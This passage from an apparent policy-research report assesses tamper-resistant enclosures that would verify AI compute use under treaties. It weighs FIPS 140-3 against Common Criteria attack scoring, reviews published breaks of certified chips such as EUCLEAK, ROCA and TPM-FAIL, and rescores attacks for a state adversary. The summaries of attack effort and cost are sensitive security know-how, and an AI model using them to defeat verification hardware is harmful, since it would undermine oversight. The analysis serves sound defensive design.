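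The criticism of ISO/IEC 17825 is that its leakage tests have fixed limits. The laboratory collects up to a set amount of data, and the module passes if no statistical link between the measurements and the secret exceeds a threshold. When the noise is random, a hundred times as many measurements reveal a signal about a tenth as strong, so a module can pass the test and still leak its key to an attacker who takes more measurements than the laboratory did.

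How much this matters depends on how often the device uses the key. If a laboratory stops after 10,000 signatures, a host state that only watched the example enclosure would need more than a year to collect as many, but far less time if it could trigger extra signatures. A Common Criteria laboratory would extrapolate to the number of signatures the attack needs, while the FIPS result shows only that the laboratory saw no leak within its limit.

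The inspectorate also has to check that a laboratory ran the tests. The Go library's certificate, for example, lists "N/A" for both non-invasive and physical security. NIST can replace the international standard's list of approved leakage tests with its own, so a certificate that names the standard doesn't show which tests the laboratory used.

### The position in late 2026

NIST let agencies use active FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems through 21 September 2026, after which the remaining certificates were due to move to its Historical List. When that date arrived, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) also gave it as the date of the move. NIST keeps the Historical List for reference and tells agencies not to use it for purchasing decisions.

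The date applies to every FIPS 140-2 certificate, so a module's move to the list is not evidence that anyone has broken it. Anyone who cites an older level 4 device as a model for the enclosure should still check which version of the standard its certificate covers. The programme stopped accepting applications for new FIPS 140-2 certificates years ago, so a newly designed enclosure would have to meet FIPS 140-3.

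It is less clear which edition of the international standard applies. ISO/IEC published a third edition of 19790 in February 2025, and atsec's *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* announced it together with the new edition of the tests. Under a sentence in FIPS 140-3, the latest editions apply. But Schaffer specifies the 2012 edition of the requirements and the 2017 edition of the tests, and NIST's web page *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, updated in April 2026, still names those two. The US programme therefore appears not to have adopted the 2025 editions, and a vendor should ask it which ones apply before paying for tests.

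The new edition of ISO/IEC 19790 would suit a verification device somewhat better. It adds ISO/IEC 17825 to its list of leakage tests and has a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. It also defines attestation, which lets someone outside the module securely verify its identity and other characteristics, such as the exact firmware it runs. An inspectorate would want this, but ISO/IEC describes it as a service that a module "can support", so the specification would have to require it.

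### The example enclosure against level 4

On paper, the example enclosure has most of what level 4 requires.

| Requirement | From level | Example enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque covering and signs of tampering | 2 | Met by the metal case and seals |
| Identifiable seals | 3 | Met; each joint has a unique seal |
| Strong case at all intended temperatures | 3 | Plausible, but needs a test, including at storage and transport temperatures |
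| Openings that resist probes | 3 | Unclear for the data path, the power cable and the inspection socket |
| Detection and response over the entire enclosure | 4 | Met by the mesh and sensors, if there are no gaps around the openings |
| Protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | 4 | Met; the sensors erase the key |
| Protection against induced faults | 4 | Missing from the specification |

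The enclosure fits the response-envelope requirement well, because its mesh covers every wall and cutting the mesh erases the key. However, it lacks fault protection, which keeps it below level 4. This is a real weakness, since one of the attack paths considered earlier used an electromagnetic pulse to make the guarantee processor accept a forged update.

The vendor also has to decide where the module ends, which is its cryptographic boundary in FIPS terms. If the boundary surrounds only the guarantee processor, the certificate won't cover the wires that bring in the measurements. If it surrounds the whole enclosure, the eight accelerators are inside the module, and the vendor has to identify the software each processor runs.

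Accelerators run whatever programs the host state gives them, and those programs will change every week. atsec's table lists modifiable operating environments, in which users can load their own software, only under levels 1 and 2. The enclosure might still earn a high physical-security level, but the vendor would have to agree with the FIPS 140 validation programme on how to treat the accelerators before claiming a high level overall.

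### An erased key does not name a culprit

Erasure is usually a good result for a bank's key-storage module, because a thief gets nothing and the bank can reload the keys from a backup. The inspectorate, however, has to investigate an erasure, because the cause could be an attack, a weak battery, a cracked mesh or a technician who dropped the enclosure.

The physical requirements summarised by AMD and atsec do not include recording what triggered the response. The example enclosure should keep such a record in memory that survives the erasure. A record that the mesh broke at three places within a second would be much more informative than no record. But the host state might learn to imitate an innocent fault, such as a slowly failing battery, so the inspectorate would still have to collect the enclosure and look for holes.

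The number of failures is only weak evidence of tampering. The specification assumes about 20 innocent failures a year. If these happen independently, chance alone will produce 25 or more in roughly one year out of six. The count would therefore be unlikely to reveal that a host state had ruined five enclosures while learning to open them, though examining those five might.

False alarms would also use up spare enclosures. If each enclosure's sensors raised one false alarm every ten years, the site's 1,000 enclosures would produce 100 a year. Together with the 20 ordinary failures a year, the site would lose ten enclosures a month, and the 50 spares would run out after five months unless the inspectorate supplied more.

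Some alarms would also go off at the same time. A broken chiller could push hundreds of enclosures out of their temperature range in an afternoon, causing them all to erase their keys. The host state might even break the chiller deliberately to get a period without reports.

FIPS 140 partly solves this problem because it allows the temperature circuits to shut the module down instead of erasing its keys. The example enclosure could shut down when it overheats, erase its key only when the mesh breaks, and resume reporting once the chiller worked again. However, the key would stay in a hot or cold enclosure, so the mesh sensors and their battery would have to keep working far outside the normal temperature range. Less sensitive mesh sensors would also reduce false alarms, but they might fail to detect a very small hole.

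### From a small module to a rack

FIPS-validated hardware that holds keys tends to be small. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports a level 3 validation for the Luna T7, a module that the manufacturer builds into products including an expansion card and a network device. Such a module has to protect keys and do cryptography, whereas the example enclosure has to surround eight working accelerators. Some designers have considered enclosing a whole rack.

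The table below uses rough dimensions and the figure of 1,200 watts per accelerator from Petrie and Aarne. The rack holds nine sets of eight accelerators.

| | Assumed size | Surface to protect | Accelerators | Heat from accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module on a card | 17 × 11 × 2 cm | 0.05 square metres | 0 | None |
| Example enclosure | 80 × 45 × 20 cm | 1.2 square metres | 8 | 9.6 kilowatts |
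| Enclosed rack | 200 × 120 × 60 cm | 8.6 square metres | 72 | 86 kilowatts |

The example enclosure has about 25 times as much surface area as the card module, and the rack has nearly 180 times as much. If defects in the mesh occur at the same rate per square metre, false alarms will rise in proportion to the area. Heating and cooling would probably make this worse, because the walls expand and contract as the accelerators start and stop running.

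A designer can encase a small module in solid resin, but resin around accelerators would trap their heat. Fans need air holes, and any hole large enough for useful airflow would also admit a probe. The example enclosure's closed cooling loop avoids air holes, but the heat still has to get past the mesh. If the designer brings coolant in from outside instead, the pipes need openings that the sensors can monitor without raising an alarm at every vibration.

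Cables raise the same difficulty, because a rack needs thick power cables and many data connections, and the mesh has to close tightly around each one. Every data connection that crosses the wall also has to pass through a guarantee processor, or the host state can use it to bypass the count.

Repairs are also harder in the enclosed rack than in a small module, which operators usually replace when it develops a fault. When one accelerator in the rack fails, the operator must either open the door, which sets off the level 3 response, or take all 72 accelerators out of service. An inspector could come to authorise the repair and load a new key afterwards, but at a large site this might be a full-time job. With smaller enclosures, each fault takes fewer accelerators out of service, but the site needs more sensors, batteries and seals.

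A rack-sized level 4 enclosure may still be possible, but experience with small modules is a poor guide to its cost, its false-alarm rate or the gaps an attacker might find.

### Choosing between the schemes

| | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the result | The required protections exist and pass set tests | No known attack within the claimed attacker's reach succeeds |
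| What it protects | Keys and other security data in the module | Whatever the security target names, such as the truth of the weekly count |
| Effort of an attack | Not scored | Scored in points |
| An unexpected attack | May lie outside the set tests | Can lower the grade if the laboratory finds it |
| Example enclosure so far | Below level 4 because fault protection is missing | Provisionally AVA_VAN.2 because of the inspection socket |

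The FIPS levels are most useful early, when the enclosure exists only as drawings. A designer can compare the drawings with the level 4 list in a few days and find gaps such as the lack of fault protection. The levels are also a reasonable way to choose a ready-made component, provided the buyer remembers which component the certificate covers.

Common Criteria is the better choice once there are complete enclosures to attack, because the security target can define the harm as a false report, and the laboratory then has to look for the easiest way to cause one. An inspectorate with enough money could demand both level 4 physical security and AVA_VAN.5 for the complete enclosure. Level 4 would make it harder for the vendor to leave out a standard protection, and AVA_VAN.5 would test whether the protections work together.

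### Why the levels do not convert

FIPS level 4 is not equivalent to AVA_VAN.5, although both are at the top of their scales. Suppose the designer of the example enclosure adds fault protection and the enclosure passes every physical requirement at level 4. If the inspection socket still allows an attack rated at 15 points, the enclosure can't pass above AVA_VAN.2. Researchers have similarly extracted keys from a real level 4 module through its software interface, without opening the case.

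An enclosure can also do better under Common Criteria than under FIPS 140. It might have no sensors but hold its low-power electronics in a resin that is extremely difficult to remove without wrecking them. If the easiest attack scores 36 points in the security-box table, the enclosure can pass at AVA_VAN.5. It still cannot reach physical level 4, because it doesn't detect or respond to tampering.

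The attack score and the FIPS level also change for different reasons. If a machine that an attacker needs becomes cheap to rent, the attack score can fall while the FIPS level stays the same. Extending the mesh to a wall that no sensible attacker would choose can raise the FIPS level without changing the score of the easiest attack.

Devices with high FIPS levels may still tend to have high AVA_VAN levels, because careful designers often do well in both schemes. Estimating one level from the other would require many similar devices graded under both, and the proposed verification enclosures have not been graded under either.

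## Checking grades against the record of graded hardware

The example enclosure has only a provisional grade, but laboratories have graded thousands of other products, and researchers have since broken some of them. If grades predict resistance, attackers should break highly graded hardware rarely, or only with great effort.

Graded hardware can fail for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. If the flaw lies outside the part of the product that the laboratory examined, the remedy is a wider security target. If the laboratory missed a flaw inside that part, the remedy is a better search. If somebody invents a technique after the evaluation that makes an attack much easier, the remedy is repeated evaluations.

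### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Infineon is one of the biggest makers of secure elements, small chips that store keys and sign with them. A designer could easily build a guarantee processor around one. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports a flaw in Infineon's software library for a common type of digital signature. The flaw lets anyone who can measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signs recover the signing key.

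Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the flawed part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for trusted platform modules (TPMs), which hold keys for computers, and at AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. Roche carried out the full attack on a smartcard and a YubiKey, a token for logging in to websites. Roche suspects that every Infineon security chip with this library is vulnerable, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied.

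The equipment cost about 10,000 euros, including the computer. Roche also used a 30,000-euro oscilloscope on the YubiKey but is confident that the cheaper oscilloscope would have been enough. The project began in early 2022 and succeeded in spring 2024, with long pauses between short periods of work. Once the method existed, an attack took a few minutes with the opened token and about 24 hours of computing. Roche thinks better software could cut the computing time to less than an hour.

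A YubiKey doesn't let anyone choose or read its keys, so Roche first practised on a cheap smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, on which an attacker can load known keys.

These figures are detailed enough to score the attack with the current smartcard table. The ranges below are an unofficial, illustrative reading of Roche's account.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
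| Elapsed time | 5–6 | 3–4 | Periods of work spread over two years; then minutes of access and up to a day of computing |
| Expertise | 5–7 | 2–4 | One or more experts; then a proficient person or an expert |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | Public documents |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten devices |
| Equipment | 1–3 | 2–4 | 10,000 to 40,000 euros |
| Known secrets | 0 | Not applicable | Practice card on public sale |
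| Total | 11–16 | 7–12 | 18–28 for both phases |

A product needs at least 31 points to pass at AVA_VAN.5. The attack would limit these chips to AVA_VAN.4 at best and AVA_VAN.2 at worst. Even if each repetition of the attack took multiple experts, the total would be only 30 points.

The score covers stealing a key but not hiding the theft. Roche opened two new YubiKeys, one in a few minutes and the other in seconds, but did not study how to repackage them without the owner noticing. In an attack on the example enclosure, that work would add points to the score.

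Repeating the attack may also take more skill than the low end of the range implies. In late 2024, NCC Group, a security company, was asked to duplicate it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the work as "particularly crafty", even though the team had Roche's full report to follow.

The laboratories missed the flaw even though it was inside the evaluated scope. This is partly excusable, because Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm. However, Roche started looking there because the operation's running time visibly varied between runs, which is a familiar warning sign in code that handles secrets.

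### Breaking a key without touching the device

An earlier flaw in Infineon's software, known as ROCA, let an attacker work out a private key from the public one, without physical access to the device. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a library for RSA, another widely used cryptographic method, generated keys from far too small a set.

The library was in devices with FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 with augmentations. It had contained the flaw since 2012 at the latest, so the grades remained in place for at least five years. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. *ROCA*, the disclosure page of CRoCS, the research group that discovered the flaw, lists Microsoft, Google, HP and Lenovo among the companies that released updates.

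For a common key length of 2,048 bits, the attack takes at most 100 years on a single processor core and half that on average. An attacker with 1,000 cores would need about 18 days for an average key. A 1,024-bit key takes less than three months on one core.

A flaw like this in a verification device could let the host state forge the device's reports. The inspectorate needs the enclosure's public key to check those reports, and the host state could probably obtain that key too. It could then compute the private key in another building, without touching the enclosure, so inspectors would find the seals and the mesh intact.

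This flaw was also inside the evaluated scope. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form, which would have made the flaw harder to see. The researchers had no source code either, but they found the flaw by generating many keys and noticing that the numbers did not look random. A laboratory could have run the same test.

It was also difficult to find every affected product. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, describe how an Austrian company's incident report went to all EU members in June 2017. The report named two vulnerable products but not the chip's maker. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and the Estonian government did not learn that the cards were vulnerable until September. An inspectorate should therefore have a list of every component and software library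 in the enclosure, including those that already have their own certificates.

### Known attacks that laboratories missed

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered a signing key from an STMicroelectronics TPM by measuring how long it took to produce signatures. They needed fewer than 40,000 signatures and an ordinary computer. They also recovered a key from Intel's firmware TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 signatures.

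The STMicroelectronics chip had a 2018 Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 with augmentations. Moghimi and colleagues reported the flaw to the company in May 2019, about a year after certification, and confirmed in September that a new version resisted the attack. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* announced firmware updates for the affected products.

The number of signatures needed would matter a great deal for the example enclosure, which makes 169 a week. If the host state could time them but not trigger extra ones, collecting 40,000 would take about four and a half years, while collecting 1,300 would take less than eight weeks.

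People disagreed about whether the laboratory should have caught the flaw. Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019), a roundup of reactions, quotes a certified evaluator, Greg McLearn, who objected that "Common Criteria does not imply side channel analysis". That is correct in general, because each security target names its own threats. But Moghimi and colleagues point out that the protection profile for TPMs, a standard template for their security targets, explicitly requires protection against timing attacks. The flaw was therefore within scope, and researchers had known about such attacks since the 1990s.

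PIN-entry terminals failed in a similar way. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined two models that were common in British shops. Both had passed an evaluation for the payment industry, and both had sensors that erased their keys if someone opened the case. The researchers still recorded card details and PINs with cheap parts that a moderately skilled criminal could use. The sensors protected the keys but left part of the path between the card and the processor exposed. In the example enclosure, the wires that carry measurements to the guarantee processor could be exposed in the same way.

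Some of these misses may have a commercial cause. Janovsky and colleagues note that vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives the laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. For a treaty device, the inspectorate could choose and pay the laboratory itself.

### Flaws outside the evaluated scope

The level 4 module whose keys researchers extracted through its software was the IBM 4758, which banks used to store keys. It was rated under the first version of FIPS 140. Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, carried out the attack in 2001. They needed an insider with certain permissions, about 20 minutes of access, and two days of computing on a circuit board that cost about $1,000. The case stayed closed, so its sensors had nothing to detect. The validation covered the hardware and the basic software that started it up, but the flaw was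 in the banking software that ran on top.

Three attacks from autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, targeted remote attestation on servers, in which a processor signs a statement about the software it is running. Several proposals for verifying AI computation would rely on remote attestation. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the other two. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on a newer type. TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends partly on the server's main processor.

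All three attacks require physical access to the server, which a host state has. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand such attacks, so none of the three disproves a resistance grade. But the attacks' low cost suggests that these products would do little to stop a host state from producing a false attestation.

Other certificates depend on assumptions that are just as convenient for the vendor. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera whose certification report assumed that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the local network. They also mention a study of a version of Windows certified at EAL4 for well-managed sites with no hostile users.

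### Flaws overtaken by new techniques

A clear example of the third cause is harder to find. The best candidate is an attack on Google's Titan login token that Roche and others published in 2021. The attack took about 10 hours with the token and another 6 hours of computing. The token used an old family of NXP chips, and the certificate for the vulnerable library dated from 2010. Attack methods improved considerably in those 11 years, so a competent laboratory in 2010 might not have found the flaw.

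Outsiders cannot be sure of this, because laboratories usually keep their tests and results confidential. The 2010 evaluators may have missed the flaw because they never tested that part of the library, or they may have tested it thoroughly with the best methods of the time, which could not reveal a flaw that a later technique did. The inspectorate would need the laboratory's full technical report to tell which happened, and it should obtain that report before it accepts a grade.

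| Case | Grade | How long it stood | Reported effort | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758, 2001 | FIPS 140-1 level 4 | About 3 years | 20 minutes of access, a $1,000 board and two days of computing | Outside the scope |
| PIN terminals, 2008 | Payment-industry approval | A few years | Cheap parts and moderate skill | Missed |
| ROCA, 2017 | EAL5 augmented; FIPS 140-2 | At least 5 years | No access; up to 100 years on one core for a 2,048-bit key | Missed |
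| TPM-FAIL, 2019 (STMicroelectronics) | EAL4 augmented | About 1 year | Fewer than 40,000 timed signatures and an ordinary computer | Missed |
| Titan, 2021 | Common Criteria, for related chips | About 11 years | 10 hours of access and 6 hours of computing | Overtaken or missed |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | AVA_VAN.5 | Up to 14 years | Two years with long pauses, and 10,000 to 40,000 euros of equipment | Missed |
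| Server attestation, 2025 | None for physical attacks | Not applicable | $50 to $1,000 of equipment | Outside the scope |

The years in the table depend on when someone chose to examine each product, so they do not measure how strong the products were. The STMicroelectronics grade stood for one year and the Infineon grade for 14, but the STMicroelectronics chip was not necessarily easier to break.

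### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

Checking whether grades generally predict resistance requires more than a few famous cases. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 active and archived Common Criteria certificates and automatically matched them with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. They found at least one flaw for 362 certificates, or about 7 per cent.

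They then tested whether products with higher levels had fewer or less serious flaws while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no consistent relationship and −1 if a higher level always goes with fewer or less serious flaws.

| | Number of flaws | Average severity of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN level | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |

So the AVA_VAN level barely predicts how many flaws a product will turn out to have, and the result for the EAL could easily be chance. However, products with higher levels tended to have less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues suggest that stricter requirements may prevent catastrophic mistakes.

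That would help the inspectorate, but there are other possible explanations. The study covers very different products, including operating systems. A large operating system that millions of people use will attract more reports than an obscure single-function device, whatever their levels. The data do not show what would happen if the same device went through a stricter evaluation.

The severity figures also come from CVSS, which gives physical attacks low exploitability scores. A hardware flaw that let the host state forge reports could therefore receive a low severity score in these data.

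An even more important limitation here is that Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of the correlations, because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They had found only two distinct flaws in certified smartcards, ROCA and the one in Titan, which together affected 23 certificates. But AVA_VAN.5 is most common among smartcards and similar chips, which also resemble a guarantee processor far more closely than most of the products that remained. The most frequent problems in the data were programming errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Similar errors are common in uncertified open-source software.

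Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates, which let a vendor make minor changes to a certified product without a full new evaluation. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. In several others, a flaw was dismissed as outside the target of evaluation, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

### Why these numbers are not a failure rate

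The 7 per cent share of certificates with a known flaw is a misleading estimate of how many certified products fail, because Janovsky and colleagues could link only 684 certificates to a product name in the vulnerability database. Among those 684, the share is 53 per cent. That figure is misleading too, since products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand, only 89 per cent of the matches to product names were correct.

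It is also unclear what to count as one failure. EUCLEAK was a single flaw, but about 80 evaluations missed it. For ROCA, Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those products. Some of the 119 may be unaffected, because a reference doesn't always mean one product contains the other. ROCA could count as one failure, 16, up to 135, or tens of millions, depending on the unit.

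Researchers also don't choose their targets at random. Roche picked the YubiKey because it was the most widespread token of its kind, and the practice card because it was cheap and easy to buy. Passports often contain Infineon chips, but Roche explains that a small independent company would find it difficult to attack products that matter so much to governments. A passport chip may therefore have no published break only because nobody has published an attempt to break it.

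Failed attempts rarely become public. Roche gave up on the Infineon project in summer 2023 and reopened it in early 2024. If the project had stayed closed, these chips would still appear unbroken, and nobody outside the company would know that an expert had tried.

Successful attacks that were kept secret are also missing, so published breaks give only a minimum number of failures and no reliable count of the devices that faced a serious attack.

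### The case for the grades

Most certified products have no published break. This is some evidence in favor of certification where capable people had a strong reason to try to break the product. Bank cards and login tokens, for example, protect money and accounts, and specialists examine them regularly. The lack of a published break is much weaker evidence when the product is obscure.

They can also argue that the successful attacks on secure elements were difficult. Roche tests such chips professionally and still needed several attempts. The researchers who attacked Titan considered it very hard to attack a protected commercial chip without a more accessible product to practise on. Roche advises people to keep using a vulnerable YubiKey rather than log in without a hardware token, because stolen passwords are a far more common threat than an attacker with a laboratory and physical access.

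This is a good defence of the chips as consumer products but a weaker defence of the grade. AVA_VAN.5 is a claim that a successful attack takes at least a certain effort, and the effort Roche reported appears to be less than that. ROCA was worse because the attacker needed no access to the device and no special equipment.

Physical barriers have a better record. Bond and Clayton did not need to defeat the 4758's tamper sensors. ROCA and TPM-FAIL also left the hardware closed, and Roche had to remove only the YubiKey's plastic case, which had no sensors. These cases suggest that going around a strong barrier is often easier than going through it. The example enclosure's provisional grade fits this pattern, since the inspection socket is its weakest point and the mesh is one of its stronger parts.

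### A monitor in the owner's lorry

The EU's digital tachograph is the closest large-scale parallel to a verification device because it has to protect its records from its owner, unlike most certified products, which protect their owner from somebody else. It records a lorry's speed and distance and the driver's hours so that the authorities can enforce rest periods. The haulier owns the lorry, employs the driver and can make money from false records.

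EU rules require Common Criteria certification at EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5 for the tachograph recorder in a lorry's cab and for its motion sensor. ENISA's security-box rules include an annex on tachographs, which has a heading for the printer drawer, an opening that the owner legitimately uses every day. The example enclosure's inspection socket needs similar attention.

Tachograph fraud has continued despite the certificates. One important form interferes with the movement signal, so the recorder, working as designed, stores and signs a false speed. The EU responded by requiring recorders to compare the sensor's signal with independent data on the lorry's movement, and newer models also record satellite positions. The equivalent for the example enclosure would be to compare the weekly count of operations with an independent measurement of the data centre's power consumption.

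The authorities rely on inspections as well as the certificate. Approved workshops inspect each tachograph at least every two years, and officers check lorries at the roadside. Newer tachographs can send a few warning signs by radio to roadside officers, who then decide which lorries to stop.

This targeting makes roadside fraud figures hard to interpret. Suppose officers stop 1,000 suspicious-looking lorries and find 50 manipulated tachographs. The share among all lorries could be well below 5 per cent, because the officers chose suspicious ones. It could also be higher, because skilful manipulation may leave nothing to find at the roadside. To estimate the true share, officers would have to stop lorries at random, and someone would have to measure how often they miss a manipulated tachograph.

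The comparison probably makes the enclosure look more secure than it is. A haulier who cheats risks a fine or the loss of a licence, and has a limited budget for cheating. Tachograph enforcement can also work reasonably well if it deters most hauliers, while a treaty with one host state has to deter that state.

### How quickly people defeat seals

The example enclosure also depends on seals, which researchers have studied extensively. Roger Johnston led a team that tested tamper-indicating seals at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, two US national laboratories. A seal counted as defeated if someone could open it and then close or replace it without the usual inspection revealing the tampering.

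The team reported results for 244 kinds of seal. One practised person with simple tools took an average of 1.4 minutes to defeat a seal, with a median of 43 seconds. Devising a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes. Expensive and electronic seals were often not much better than cheap ones.

The 244 kinds of seal were not a random sample, and many were ordinary commercial seals for cargo or equipment. The times assume a practised attacker, and a host state with 50 spare enclosures could certainly practise. They do not include getting through the mesh or rewiring the accelerators, so they cannot be used as an estimate for the whole enclosure, but they give a reason to doubt that its seals will add much to its score. In both EU tables, a step that takes less than an hour adds no points for time by itself, and an attacker working at the average speed could defeat 40 seals in an hour.

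However, a seal's main purpose is to leave evidence of tampering, and inspection can be improved without changing the seal. Johnston's team argued that inspectors should practise on already attacked seals to learn which small marks to look for. Under the example specification, they only compare each seal with a factory photograph. Training them on skilfully resealed enclosures would not change the device's grade, but could make them much more likely to notice an attack.

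## Grading against a state attacker

The Common Criteria tables assign points for what an attacker has to learn, buy or hire to make an attack work. A criminal who wants to open a payment terminal has to acquire almost all of this, but a host state already has the building, the enclosures, a staff of specialists and perhaps the design documents. Some of the points in a device's score therefore don't represent any effort for the state.

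### What a state still has to pay for

A state has far more time than the tables allow for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip metering needs 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. A state that took part from the beginning could look for attacks for five and a half to eight years before most of the devices were in place. In the security-box table, those years would score 5 points for identification, the same as five weeks of work.

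According to ENISA's notes on that table, attackers who study a mesh for longer have a better chance of slipping a needle between two of its tracks, and those who study the resin for longer find a better solvent. ENISA also warns evaluators not to underestimate "brain surgery", in which an attacker slowly cuts away material and stops just short of the sensor.

The time for each repetition has firmer limits, because the host state has to finish with an enclosure before the next inspection, and a change of key can shorten that period. If a key changes every week and stealing it takes two weeks, ENISA treats the attack as not exploitable. Weekly key changes would not prevent rewiring, however, because the genuine guarantee processor would sign the false counts with whatever key was current.

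Specialists cost a state little money, since it can assign them to the work, but each one might reveal the attack. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six layers, and they expect the programmes' effectiveness to depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. An attack that needs 30 people is therefore riskier for a state than one that needs three. The tables don't show this difference, because they count both two and 30 experts in different fields as multiple experts.

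Against a state attacker, a device mostly loses its points for secret knowledge. OpenPRoT is an open-source project for trusted start-up hardware and firmware. Its *Threat Model* rates knowledge of the product as public, except for signing keys. A treaty device with a shared design would be in the same position. In the smartcard table, a developer can earn up to 9 points for identification by restricting essential information to a few people. Publishing the design would lose those points, even if outside reviewers then found and fixed several flaws. The lower score is still right here, because secrecy never protected the device from a state that already had the documents.

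The tables also include points for obtaining samples. The host state already has plenty, and if it has the design, it can build copies without genuine keys. But in the security-box table, any attack that uses a sample scores above zero on this factor. If a laboratory scored the defeat of 20 enclosures as a single attack, it would award 20 points for fully operational samples, even though all of them were already running in the attacker's own building.

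Equipment is harder to judge. ENISA defines standard equipment as "readily available to the attacker", which could include nearly everything for a state with a good chip laboratory. But ENISA's list assigns each machine to a category, so an evaluator would probably still rate a 3-D X-ray tomograph as bespoke. Some of the points for bespoke equipment may reflect the risk of exposure, as with experts. Manufacturers know who buys the most sophisticated machines and control most of the second-hand market, so a new purchase could attract an intelligence agency's attention. A state that bought its machines years ago for other work doesn't run that risk.

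The last factor, window of opportunity, is the easiest to settle. A host state runs no risk of detection in its own data centre between annual inspections, so its access is unlimited, like the car owner's in Breier and Hou's ratings.

### The example enclosure loses a grade

The rewiring attack on the example enclosure originally scored 37 points under the security-box table. Each row of the table below removes one more of the host state's advantages and keeps the changes from the rows above.

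| Change | Points | Highest AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 (High) | 5 |
| Design knowledge is public | 35 (High) | 5 |
| On-site access is unlimited | 32 (Moderate) | 4 |
| Samples earn no points | 24 (Enhanced-Basic) | 3 |
| All equipment counts as standard | 18 (Enhanced-Basic) | 3 |
| Experts earn no points | 10 (No rating) | None |

The first two changes follow from ENISA's definitions, because each host state would be a customer and every customer would have the design. If access is also unlimited, the enclosure's rating drops from High to Moderate, even though its hardware is unchanged.

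The last three changes go beyond the rules and show why the rescoring has to stop somewhere. Once samples and experts earn nothing and all equipment is standard, the only other points left are for time. No enclosure could then score more than 15, which is enough for AVA_VAN.2. An excellent enclosure and a mediocre one would score almost the same, so the scale would no longer help anyone choose between them. The score of 32 is the most useful for comparing designs, as long as the inspectorate remembers that it includes 8 points for samples the host state already has.

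The other two tables now give the same maximum level, AVA_VAN.4. Under the smartcard table, which never gave points for avoiding detection, the attack's score falls only from 30 to 28. Under the general table, the six-week version falls from 26 to 22. But an attack that takes more than six months still scores 34 under the general table, which allows level 5, a generous result for the enclosure when the attacker can spend several years.

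The same two changes hurt the provisional grade more. They reduce the lowest estimate for the attack through the inspection socket from 15 points to 12. Until someone closes that path, the enclosure doesn't qualify for any level against a host state.

The inspectorate can recover some of the lost points by guarding the enclosures itself. If a day's work beside an enclosure carried a real risk of discovery, the window of opportunity would be moderate again, and the rewiring attack would score 35, just enough for High.

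### There is no grade above High

A device that scores well after this rescoring can still be weak against a state attacker, because the top band has no upper limit. Adding the largest entries in each table gives the following totals.

| Table | Top band starts at | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| General methodology | 25 | 57 |
| Smartcards | 31 | 76 |
| Security boxes | 35 | 94 |

The smartcard total leaves out up to 6 points for removing a chip's package. The security-box total assumes the attack needs more than ten fully operational samples in each phase. Real attacks would rarely reach these totals. But because "not practical" attacks also count as High, the smartcard table's top band covers everything from attacks that score 31 points to attacks nobody could usefully carry out.

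An attack at the bottom of that band is not especially demanding. Suppose the easiest attack on one chip takes an expert more than a month to develop, using internal design documents and a 150,000-euro machine. Another expert with a similar machine needs three weeks to repeat it. This scores exactly 31. The easiest attack on a second chip might take several teams with different custom-built machines, more than four months of development, over 100 sample chips and information that only a few employees have. That attack could easily score more than 50. Both chips would pass at AVA_VAN.5, but most intelligence services could presumably manage the first attack without much trouble.

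A laboratory has little reason to find out how far a device's resistance exceeds the minimum for its attack potential band, so a treaty inspectorate would have to pay for the extra work.

### How RAND describes state attackers

A scale from RAND, a US research institute, does separate states from lesser attackers. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, covers how to stop the theft of trained models and sorts attack operations into five classes by the resources behind them.

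| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
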